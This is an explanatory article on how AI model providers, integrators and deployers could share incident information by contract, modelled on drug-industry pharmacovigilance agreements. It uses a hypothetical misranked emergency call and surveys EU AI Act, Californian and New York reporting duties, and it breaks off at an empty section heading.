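# Contractual safety reporting duties between AI model providers and deployers

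## The AI supply chain and what each company can see

Contractual safety reporting duties are promises between companies to tell one another when an artificial intelligence (AI) product causes harm or nearly does. They matter because usually one firm trains a model, another builds software on it and a third uses the software, so each has different evidence when something goes wrong. Laws in the European Union and some American states also require certain companies to report harmful events to public authorities, but a company can only report what it knows. Drug makers face a similar difficulty. When two of them share a medicine, they sign a safety data exchange agreement, which sets out who collects, assesses and reports suspected side effects. How far AI companies could copy that arrangement depends first on which part of the product each company makes and what evidence it can see.

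### The three roles

A model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, one that can handle many unrelated tasks, and supplies it to others. It may offer an online interface where customers send text and get answers back, or let customers download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. An integrator builds a product or service on someone else's model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

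European law uses these terms differently. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full definition. An integrator therefore usually counts as the provider of an AI system, while the company behind the model is the provider of a model. The Act also has a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a company that integrates a model into a system, even if the model is its own. When a guideline or contract refers to "the provider", it is worth checking whether it means the provider of the model or of the system.

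One company can hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. A company may also be upstream of one firm (nearer to the model's origin) and downstream of another. Supply chains often have more than three links. Cloud companies rent out computers, data suppliers provide training data, and other firms make the tools used by AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that these toolmakers are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.

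### A death after an emergency call

In a hypothetical case, a city's emergency-call centre, the deployer, uses software that turns each call into text and suggests how urgent the call is. A small firm, the integrator, wrote the software, which sends the text through an online interface to a model belonging to a large company, the model provider. One evening a man rings because his wife feels faint and her jaw aches. The software ranks the call as low priority, the ambulance goes to other addresses first, and the woman dies.

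The case is ordinary. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) address the sorting of emergency calls under point 5(d) of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

None of the three companies can tell what went wrong from its own records alone. The step that turns speech into text may have dropped the word "jaw". The software firm may have changed its instructions to the model the week before to reduce false emergencies. The model company may have released an update that made the model less cautious about vague symptoms. A dispatcher may have doubted the ranking and found no quick way to override it. Or each part may have worked roughly as its maker intended, but the combination failed.

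The death makes this an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction leads to harm. If a dispatcher had noticed the jaw pain and moved the call to the top of the queue, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The software would have made the same mistake, with the same lesson for the software firm, but the only record might have been the dispatcher's memory.

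People who collect such events disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development requires actual harm, as does the AI Act's category of "serious incident", which triggers reports to authorities. The researchers also note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

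### Who sees what

A prompt is the text that goes into a model, and an output is what comes back. System instructions are the standing text that an integrator adds to every request, for example "rank this call from one to five". Tool permissions determine what the model may do beyond writing text, such as looking up an address or changing the dispatch queue. A safety classifier is a program that scans prompts and outputs for forbidden or dangerous content.

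The table is an illustration of how the evidence might fall in the emergency-call case. Contracts and technical settings can move the lines.

| Evidence | Call centre (deployer) | Software firm (integrator) | Model company (model provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Hears the call and sees the ranking, but not the full text sent to the model | Sees both, if it keeps logs | Receives both; storage and staff access depend on its terms |
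| System instructions | Usually cannot see them | Writes them | Receives them, without the reasons behind them |
| Tool permissions | Knows what access it granted to its own systems | Sets them in the software | Sees which tools the request offers the model, but little of their effect |
| Model version | Often does not know it | Knows the version it asked for, but not every change behind it | Knows it in full |
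| Safety-classifier alerts | Sees none | Sees its own filters' alerts, and the model company's only if passed on | Sees its own |
| The harm itself | Learns of the death, but may not connect it with the software | Knows only if someone reports it | Knows only if someone reports it |
| Similar failures at other customers | Sees none | Sees them among its own customers, if they report | Could compare many integrators, if reports arrive |

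The case also assumes that the model runs on the model company's machines. If the software firm had downloaded the weights and run the model itself, the model company would see no prompts, outputs or alerts.

The companies in the bottom two rows are the hardest cases. The call centre is close to the harm but sees only its own use of the software. The model company has the widest view, which matters because the same weakness could be misranking calls in twenty other cities, but its logs don't show which call was the fatal one.

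The provider's safety classifiers would probably not help. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers layer real-time filters that screen prompts and outputs, slower classifiers that recheck flagged exchanges, and offline monitors that periodically review aggregated logs. The real-time filters look for harmful content or breaches of the provider's policies. "Priority four" is an ordinary answer that contains neither, and recognizing that it is wrong for a woman whose jaw aches requires knowing what happened to her.

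The model-version row matters because providers can change an AI system without notifying the organisations that deploy it, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) observe in *Whose Risks Count?*. A call centre that sees rankings drift in March may have no way of learning that the provider changed the system in February.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that typically each company sees only the components it manages and nobody observes all of them together. They illustrate this with a hypothetical support chatbot at a workplace. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and a model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's ordinary stress ends up in a formal report.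 An engineer who tested the database, the outside service or the model separately could easily miss the problem, because it arises from what each one passes to the next. Even complete logs from one company may therefore not be enough to find the cause. Neumann and Singh note that an openly available model would not solve this, since the software around it can stay closed. They do not measure how often such chains fail.

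### Passing information up and down

Two kinds of message could fill the gaps in the table. An upstream report carries incident information from a deployer or integrator towards the model provider. In the example, the call centre tells the software firm about the death and the ranking, and the software firm adds its logs and tells the model company. A downstream notice goes from the model provider towards integrators and deployers. If the model company finds that its last update made the model less cautious about vague symptoms, it warns every integrator that might be affected, and they warn their customers.

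*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know about risks that arose earlier in the supply chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when several companies' technologies are combined, so they appear only once the system is in use.

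A contract can address secrecy fairly directly by requiring the supplier to disclose what it knows, but a supplier can't disclose a problem it has never noticed. In that case, a company further down the chain has to report the problem to the supplier first. Risks that arise from a combination of the companies' systems are harder still to address, because someone has to compare the call centre's recording with the software firm's logs and the model company's version history. A duty to send a short notice does not ensure that anyone makes this comparison.

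### How faults come to light

The case for upstream reports rests partly on the claim that people catch many problems that automatic monitoring misses. The most useful figures come from inside Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud business. For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents from the company's incident database, covering June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from other cloud services for comparison. An "incident" in that database is a fault in a service, whether or not it harmed anyone.

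People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In the other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. The monitors were also less reliable for generative AI, where 11.0% of the incidents they raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated coverage. That seems fair, but the study counts Microsoft's own engineers and its customers together as "people". Part of the gap may reflect how new the AI services were, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. The data also come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since. Nor does the 38.3% estimate how many harmful AI errors only a person would notice, because most of the faults were not bad outputs such as a misranked call. When the researchers read a set of high-severity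 AI incidents by hand, they classed 49.8% as degraded performance, such as slow or failing services, and 35.7% as failures to deploy a model or other resource. Only 14.5% were cases of "invalid inference", in which the model ran without error but returned something bad, or a content filter malfunctioned.

The study is more suggestive about the smaller category, which resembles the emergency call. Users often identified and reported invalid outputs, which the researchers describe as hard to detect automatically. They also found that one symptom could have several causes. For instance, worn-out graphics processors could make a model produce gibberish. A customer can see the gibberish, but only the company running the machines can trace it to a faulty processor.

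Human reports were also harder to handle. Monitors usually attach diagnostic data and the name of the failing service, and 90.7% of the incidents they detected went to the right team first time. Of the AI incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to be reassigned to another team, and human-reported incidents took longer to resolve. A single company handled all of these incidents, with one database, one set of on-call engineers and a strong commercial reason to fix the fault. The call centre, the software firm and the model company share no database unless they agree to create one.

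Companies also cannot count on reading about each other's failures in public. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents from public databases with the filings that US-listed companies must make for investors. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The low share does not necessarily mean that companies concealed incidents, because the filings exist to inform investors and a single failure may be trivial to a very large company. But a software firm will rarely learn about a failure in another city from these filings. The public databases depend on press coverage, so they omit any misranked call that no journalist hears about. Reports of serious incidents under the AI Act will go to authorities and not to the public.

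Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes downstream companies can manage risks using assurances and disclosures from upstream, an assumption that may fail when the information is late or too coarse. For toolmakers and other suppliers outside its main categories, they write, the Act relies primarily on contracts to get information shared. A small integrator may struggle to negotiate good terms, especially if it cannot easily switch suppliers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another supplier.

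In the emergency-call case, the facts needed to explain one woman's death are split across the records of three organisations. These are linked mainly by two contracts, one between the call centre and the software firm and one between the software firm and the model company. The call centre, which knows the woman died, may have no contract with the model company, which knows how the model changed.

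## How drug companies divide safety reporting by contract

Like an AI product, a medicine can pass through several companies. One firm may develop it, license a second to sell it abroad, and pay a third to deliver it to pharmacies and answer doctors' questions. A doctor who suspects that the medicine has harmed a patient may call any of them. In a safety data exchange agreement, the companies settle in advance what each will do after such a call. The industry also calls this a "pharmacovigilance agreement". Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects.

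### Why the agreements exist

Drug regulators put the main reporting duty on the marketing authorisation holder, the company licensed to sell a medicine in a given territory. The holder can pay others to do the work but remains responsible for it. Under Module I of the EU's Good Pharmacovigilance Practices, guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the holder keeps ultimate responsibility for every safety task, including those a subcontractor performs (English version published by Romania's medicines regulator, ANM, 2013). The British regulator likewise warned companies that penalties fall on the holder (MHRA, 2018). It does not arbitrate between contract partners, and its inspectors assess the holder's performance even when the root cause is a private contractual failure.

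A holder can therefore miss a legal deadline because a distributor in another country forgot to forward a message. Module VI addresses this by calling for "explicit procedures and detailed agreements" between the holder and any person or organisation it has a contract with (quoted in Singer, Pileggi and colleagues, *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*, 2023). The procedures have to cover how and how quickly the companies exchange safety information and which of them files with the regulator, and they should prevent two companies from submitting the same case. Module I adds that the contract should contain agreed definitions and explain how the holder will check that its partner is complying.

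The EU's binding rules on the content of these contracts are narrower. The contract rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which have applied since 12 February 2026, cover safety tasks that a holder subcontracts. The contract must describe the subcontractor's role and require the subcontractor to exchange safety data with the holder where relevant and to accept audits and inspections. The subcontractor needs the holder's written consent to pass a task to another company, and the same terms then bind that company. These rules do not cover two holders who sell the same medicine without working for each other, so the guidance matters more for them.

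The closest American rule, section 314.80 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, doesn't require a contract. It requires the company that holds a drug's approval to report, and it extends part of that duty to any manufacturer, packer or distributor named on the label. Those companies can meet their duty by sending reports of serious reactions to the approval holder within five calendar days. The rule leaves the companies to arrange the details.

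European and American regulators also share a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. The current version, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in March 2026. The FDA issued its own copy that month as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). Under the guideline, the holder must meet its deadlines regardless of its contracts, so partners should pass data to one another as quickly as possible. National rules still differ on which cases a company must report.

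### One case from the doctor to the regulator

For example, a hospital doctor in Lisbon might ring the local distributor of a blood-pressure tablet about her patient, a 58-year-old man who is in hospital with liver failure three weeks after starting it. The distributor promotes the tablet in Portugal and answers questions about it for the authorisation holder, a company in Denmark.

The distributor's call-taker needs four things for this to be a valid case report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected reaction and at least one suspected medicine. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. The patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous if the company knows there is one. A remark that "a few patients" had liver trouble would not qualify until someone linked the reaction to a particular patient. EMA expects companies to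 follow up on missing elements, but this doctor has supplied all four within a minute.

The call-taker writes down the doctor's account. The reporting clock starts then, even though nobody in Denmark knows about the case yet. Day zero is the date on which anyone working for the holder, including a contractual partner acting on its behalf, has enough information to see that the case meets the four criteria. The holder therefore has good reason to give its distributor a short deadline for forwarding the record. Singer and colleagues surveyed 378 agreements and found that these deadlines vary considerably.

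In Denmark, the holder's staff enter the case in their safety database, check that they don't already have it from another source and code the liver failure using a standard medical dictionary. A medical reviewer then makes two, sometimes three, judgments that determine how quickly the company must report.

- **Seriousness.** A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay, leaves lasting disability or causes a birth defect. Other medically important events can also count. Liver failure in a hospital patient is clearly serious.
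- **Expectedness.** The reviewer compares the reaction with the product information that doctors receive in that country. If the reaction is missing, or the reported one differs in nature or severity, it is unexpected. In case of doubt the reviewer treats it as unexpected. Even a listed reaction becomes unexpected if the patient dies, unless the product information warns that it can kill.
- **Causality.** The doctor rang unprompted, and the guideline treats such a report as implying that she suspects the medicine. Nobody has to show that it caused the liver failure. If the report had come from a study or a patient support programme, the holder would have to submit it only if the reporter or the holder thought a causal link was at least a reasonable possibility.

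Under the guideline, whoever first receives a report should review its medical content. A distributor's call-taker may not be able to do that, so the agreement needs to name the company that makes these judgments, which here is the holder. The holder may also need to judge whether a reaction is expected separately for different countries, because the same tablet may carry different product information in each.

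The reviewer asks the distributor to call the doctor back, in Portuguese, to get the patient's liver tests and find out what else he was taking. The holder doesn't wait for her reply before sending the first report. Because the reaction is both serious and unexpected, the holder must report it as soon as possible and within 15 calendar days of day zero. It sends the case electronically, in the standard E2B format, to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions. If the doctor later calls to say the patient has died, a new reporting period begins for the follow-up report. The holder also sends the case to any partner that needs it for another territory, and that partner checks it against its own product information and its regulator's rules.

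### What goes into an agreement

That telephone call went smoothly because the two companies had already agreed who would do what. Regulators set requirements for these agreements but don't issue a template.

An agreement starts with its scope, a list of products and territories. One company can hold the marketing authorization for a tablet in Portugal while another holds it for the same tablet in Spain, so a call-taker needs to know which company a case concerns. Keeping the list current takes a lot of work. *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement (“PVA”) required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2022), a position paper from Medicines for Europe, the trade association for makers of off-patent medicines, describes large companies with hundreds or even thousands of licensing relationships. For cases that reach the wrong company by accident, the association suggests a short memorandum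 covering every product. A company would forward a case that concerned only its partner's medicine. If the case also concerned one of its own medicines, the company would report it without forwarding it, to avoid a duplicate report.

The agreement also names people. Each holder selling in the EU must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works there and whom regulators can reach at any hour. Under Module I, this person helps prepare contracts with partners, which stops the commercial team from signing a deal that the safety department can't carry out.

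One company usually keeps the global safety database of cases from every territory. Medicines for Europe says that for a new medicine this is the originator. The other partners send cases to the database and may need information from it, so the contract has to settle who owns the records and who can access them. MHRA insists that a marketing authorisation holder have access to its safety data even when a contractor runs the database, because the holder may need the source records to answer a regulator's question.

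The partners then decide which cases to exchange. Serious reactions are obvious candidates. Under the shared guideline, holders should also record overdoses, medication errors, use during pregnancy and failures of a medicine to work, even if no reaction followed. Some countries also require reports of near misses, in which someone catches a medication error before it reaches a patient, and these reports need no identifiable patient. Companies use the E2B format where regulators have adopted it and may use an older paper-style form elsewhere.

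Doctors also describe adverse reactions in journals. If three holders find the same article and each files a report, the regulator receives the same case three times. An agreement can avoid this by naming one company to search the literature. It also names the company that writes the periodic safety reports, which weigh a medicine's benefits against everything known about its risks. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, these reports must include updates on whether the holder has carried out its risk-reduction measures and how well they work.

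Signal detection is the search for patterns across cases that suggest a new risk or a change in a known one. For example, six liver failures in different countries could lead to a warning, even though any one of them may mean little alone. The agreement assigns this search and requires the partners to share what they find. In the EU, holders must also monitor EudraVigilance and use its data alongside their own sources, which gives them a partial check on what their partners send.

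A holder audits its subcontractors according to the risk of the work they do. Under the 2025 regulation, it must audit them even if the contract has no audit clause yet, and regulators may inspect them too. MHRA also recommends that contracts require a contractor to share relevant inspection findings in anonymised form, because contractors often serve several drug companies and a fault found in the work for one may affect the others.

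The last part of the agreement covers what happens when the partnership ends. The holder must still have the records, and MHRA suggests that it keep copies of any that exist nowhere else. MHRA inspectors had found that poorly planned data transfers left holders without complete records when they needed them, which led to failures in signal detection, periodic reports and case submissions. The agency advises companies to write a transition period into the contract and to agree in advance how they will resolve disputes about safety decisions. Under Module I, the holder must keep its data on a medicine for at least ten years after the authorisation ends, which can easily be long after the partnership is over.

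### Distributors, co-marketing partners and co-developers

A distributor typically has no authorisation of its own for the medicine. Medicines for Europe considers an agreement to exchange cases unnecessary if the distributor only stores and delivers boxes, but necessary if it promotes the medicine or appears on the leaflet, because doctors and patients will then bring it their complaints. The distributor has to recognise a case and forward it quickly to the authorisation holder, which files the report.

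Co-marketing partners sell the same medicine under different brand names, each with its own authorisation, so both answer to regulators. The licensee always sends its adverse event reports to the originator, which tracks the medicine's safety worldwide. The originator sends its own reports to the licensee if regulators in the licensee's territory require it. When the partnership ends, the licensee normally has to transfer its authorisation back to the originator.

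Co-developers work together before the medicine is on sale, so their agreement must also cover harm to volunteers in clinical trials. Singer and colleagues explain that agreements are meant to meet reporting duties wherever one of the partners holds a trial application or a marketing licence. Which partner files therefore depends on which one applied to run the trial in that country. The partners largely negotiate how to divide the remaining work, and the division may have to change once the medicine goes on sale.

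Safety reporting duties are disputed for off-patent medicines, where a company may sell a rival the right to use its registration file and then manufacture the tablets for that rival. Some companies read Module VI as requiring the two to exchange cases from around the world. Medicines for Europe argues that they need no agreement, and attributes the dispute to the lack of standard definitions for terms such as "same medicinal product" and "partnership". Its members would save money if regulators accepted its view, and the paper doesn't represent the position of EMA or any national authority. But the problem it describes is believable, because if dozens of companies exchange every case and each edits its copy before filing, regulators have to merge many versions of the same event.

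### Why negotiations stall

Even experienced companies take a long time to negotiate these agreements. Singer and colleagues describe partners that have different internal procedures and each need to receive a case early enough to process it before the legal deadline. Companies don't usually tell outsiders how they handle safety data, so neither side knows whether the other's proposal is unusual or simply reflects how its department works.

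TransCelerate BioPharma, a consortium of about twenty drug companies, ran a project to speed up negotiation of these agreements. Its *Pharmacovigilance Agreements Optimization* attributes the delays to ambiguous terms, complicated contracts and a lack of data on the deadlines that other companies accept. Vocabulary was a large part of the problem. When TransCelerate asked member companies which terms their agreements defined, they listed more than 300, including some that meant the same thing. Partners could argue at length about a definition before discussing who would do the work.

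The project produced five tools:

- a process map, which follows an agreement from the first contact between the companies to its termination
- a glossary, which cuts the long list to 30 key terms
- a table of contents, with points to consider under each heading in place of ready-made clauses
- figures on the exchange deadlines in member companies' agreements
- guidance on planning and carrying out audits of marketing partners

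TransCelerate chose not to write a standard contract, and as of March 2025 it considered the project complete and planned no updates. It describes shorter negotiations as a potential benefit but gives no measurements, so it is hard to know how much the tools have helped. AI companies would start with fewer shared standards than drug companies, which struggled to agree on contract terms even though they already had a shared medical dictionary and an international definition of a serious reaction.

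### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several people have looked to drug regulation for ideas about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew lessons for general-purpose models from the US Food and Drug Administration in *Safe before sale* (2023). The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the state governor's request, recommended adverse event reporting for AI. Both concentrate on what governments should do. The contracts between drug companies have had much less attention, and no similar agreement between AI companies appears to be public. Such agreements may still exist, since drug companies seldom discuss the details of theirs either.

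Drugs and AI models do share a basic problem. The Lisbon doctor and the Danish holder each have part of the evidence, like the three organisations in the emergency-call case. The distributor's agreement with the holder gets the facts from one to the other even if the doctor doesn't know which company is responsible. Drugs and AI models are also both used in many places at once, so a pattern may appear only when someone compares cases. A regulator who receives three partial accounts of one death would benefit from an agreement that makes one company responsible for putting them together.

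The rule for starting the clock is also worth copying. A drug company's deadline runs from when its distributor hears of a case, not from when its own safety department does, so the company gains no time if the distributor is slow to pass the case on. But the rule works because a regulator enforces it against the holder of the marketing authorisation, and a general-purpose AI model doesn't need such an authorisation. A contract between AI companies can name a lead reporter, the party that files with the authority, and make it pay damages for failing to file, but it can't make a regulator treat that company as the one responsible.

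The number of partners is a more serious difficulty. An originator and its co-marketing partner can spend months on an agreement and then meet regularly about it. A model company may have thousands of integrators, many of them small, and is unlikely to negotiate separately with each. Its situation is closer to that of off-patent drug makers, whose trade association, Medicines for Europe, wants to abandon much of this exchange between companies. Under its proposal, each marketing authorisation holder would report only to the authority in the country where the case arose, and the authorities would share reports with each other. The association also claims that combining five large company databases would reveal no signal that one of them didn't already show. Its paper offers no data for this, and the claim seems doubtful for rare reactions, where each company may hold a single case. Still,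 the drug industry's experience suggests that a model company should use standard reporting terms, or a shared database, if it wants reports from all its customers.

A medicine's active ingredient stays the same after sale, so a liver failure from 2019 is still evidence about the tablet patients take today. But an AI product can change at any time, through a model update or new instructions from the integrator. An AI case report would therefore need to record the model version, instructions and tools available at the time, or nobody could tell which earlier reports were comparable.

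Medicines for Europe sees no need for a safety reporting agreement once a licensee makes an off-patent medicine independently, because the two products will come to differ. The same reasoning would end incident sharing when an integrator downloads a model's weights and modifies them. The parallel is awkward because at that point the model company can no longer see how people use its model, yet a weakness from the original training could survive in every modified copy.

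The four elements of a valid case report need some adjustment for AI. Requiring an identifiable patient keeps rumours out of drug databases, but an AI fault may first appear as a pattern, such as a week in which the software ranked too many urgent calls as minor, before anyone has linked it to a particular person. The requirement for a suspected product is easier to adapt. Under the drug guideline, both medicines count as suspects when a reporter suspects that they interacted. The call centre could likewise list the speech-to-text tool, the ranking software and the model in one report without guessing which one failed.

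Expectedness is harder to apply to AI because it depends on a list of known reactions. An AI supplier would first have to publish its product's known failures in enough detail for someone to check a report against them.

Causation is harder to judge for AI than for drugs in some respects. A drug reviewer can ask whether the illness began after the patient took the medicine, whether another disease explains it and what the laboratory tests showed. In the emergency-call case, a reviewer would have to decide whether a correct ranking would have brought an ambulance in time, and whether an attentive dispatcher should have overridden the wrong one. Reviewers have less established practice to draw on for such questions. But the Lisbon doctor doesn't have to settle causation before she calls, and an AI agreement needn't require the call centre to settle it before reporting either. Investigators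 of an AI failure may also be able to rerun the event, which a doctor can't safely do with a patient in liver failure. If the companies have kept the recording, the instructions and the exact model version, they can put the same call through the software many times and count how often it is ranked as low priority.

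## What the law requires providers and deployers to report

Drug companies write their safety agreements around duties that regulators already enforce. AI companies have fewer such duties, and most are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws, while the EU has postponed a large part of its rules. The table shows the main duties as of early December 2026.

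| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | The system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | "Immediately"; 24 hours in draft guidance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably later in practice |
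| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | National cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
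| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | State oversight office | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The first two rows cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that the laws in Annex I regulate. The national authorities in the table are market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale.

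### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

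The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission released its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* for consultation in September 2025 to fill in the details. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Companies are therefore planning around a draft that the Commission may still change and that was clearly unfinished, since several of its lists end in an ellipsis in square brackets.

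Under the draft, a misclassification can be an incident if the harm would not have happened without it, and a likely causal link is enough. In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the emergency call, an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. The woman's death would probably qualify as an incident on that reading. The software firm might object that she would have died even if the ambulance had come at once, or it might blame the dispatcher, because the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by a system's users. But an investigation would have to settle these objections, and a provider that waits for the outcome before filing could easily miss its deadline.

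For harm to health, the draft borrows from the rules on medical devices, so a hospital stay is enough to require a report. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For fundamental rights, the Commission would require a report only when an infringement significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system rejects candidates because of their ethnicity. The draft isn't entirely consistent, since it also lists one person's wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm.

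### From the deployer to the authority

When a deployer identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the system's provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft counts a provider as unreachable if it hasn't answered for 24 hours, so if a provider leaves its incident mailbox unattended over a weekend, its customer could have to start the official report.

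The same article covers some near misses. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to its instructions, the deployer must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. One misranked call that a dispatcher corrects may not trigger this duty, but a week of such calls could. Stopping is a heavy burden for an emergency-call centre with no other software, which gives the centre a reason not to look too hard for a pattern of errors.

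The provider of the system then has 15 days to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider must report sooner if it can. If it doesn't have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

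The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and gave the AI Office sole responsibility for certain systems. These include most systems whose model and software come from the same company or corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and systems that banks or police forces provide. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems in the AI Office's remit report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority where the provider is based.

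In the emergency-call case, the software firm would report to its national authority, because another company makes the model. If the model company sold its own call-ranking product, it would report a similar death to the AI Office. A single weakness in the model could therefore lead to reports to both bodies. A contract that names a lead reporter also has to name the right authority, and the right authority can change if one company buys the other.

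### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Under Article 73(9) of the AI Act, providers of Annex III systems that are already subject to equivalent reporting rules under another EU law need only report infringements of fundamental rights under the Act. According to the Commission's draft, the laws on critical infrastructure, network security and finance contain such rules. For example, an electricity company would report a major outage under those laws, but it would report under the AI Act if its software had used a proxy for household income to select whose power to cut.

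The Act gives the exception to providers with equivalent duties of their own, although the draft's wording sometimes implies that it covers a whole sector. A firm that sells credit-scoring software to a bank may not share the bank's duty to report to financial regulators. If both assume that the bank's rules cover everything, the AI Act report may go unfiled.

Article 73(10) makes a similar exception for AI in medical devices, whose makers already report deaths and injuries under device law. The AI Act's reporting rules don't apply at all to AI in cars, aircraft and certain other products with their own safety regimes. The 2026 amendments added machinery to that group and require the Commission to write equivalent requirements, including some based on Article 73, into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The draft guidance predates this change and still lists machinery among the products whose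 makers must report under Article 73.

### A duty that may have nobody to bind yet

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as the law firm Orrick's client briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

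Those sections contain Article 26(5), the deployer's duty to tell its provider, and Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between a system's provider and its suppliers. Article 73 is outside them, in Chapter IX, and keeps its original date of 2 August 2026. But it applies to "providers of high-risk AI systems", and the EU postponed Article 6, which contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

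Lawyers have said little about this mismatch. White & Case advises in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III and leaves other duties for high-risk systems in place, but it gives the transparency rules as its example. In September, a widely used online copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, still gave the August 2026 date. The European Commission announced the same date when it published its draft guidance, before the amendment, and doesn't appear to have said since then whether Article 73 already binds anyone.

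Article 73 probably has no practical effect on Annex III systems until the Annex III rules begin in December 2027. A company can hardly be the provider of a high-risk system before the rule that makes its system high-risk applies. The amended Article 111(2) also supports this reading. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which seems to exempt every high-risk system on sale today, at least for now. The Commission's deadline for guidance on post-market monitoring, the neighbouring duty in Article 72, is also now September 2027, shortly before the Annex III rules begin. A court could disagree and read Article 73 literally, because the legislators listed the sections they wanted to postpone and left it out.

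Even if the literal reading is right, the result would be odd. The software firm would have to report the woman's death to the authority, but the call centre would have no duty under the Act to tell the firm about it until December 2027. Before then, the firm can rely only on its contract or its customer's goodwill to find out.

Under Article 111(2), an emergency-call product that went on sale in 2026 could stay outside the rules well after 2027, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change. A software firm whose supplier updates the model every few months may struggle to argue that its design has stayed the same.

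### What model providers must report

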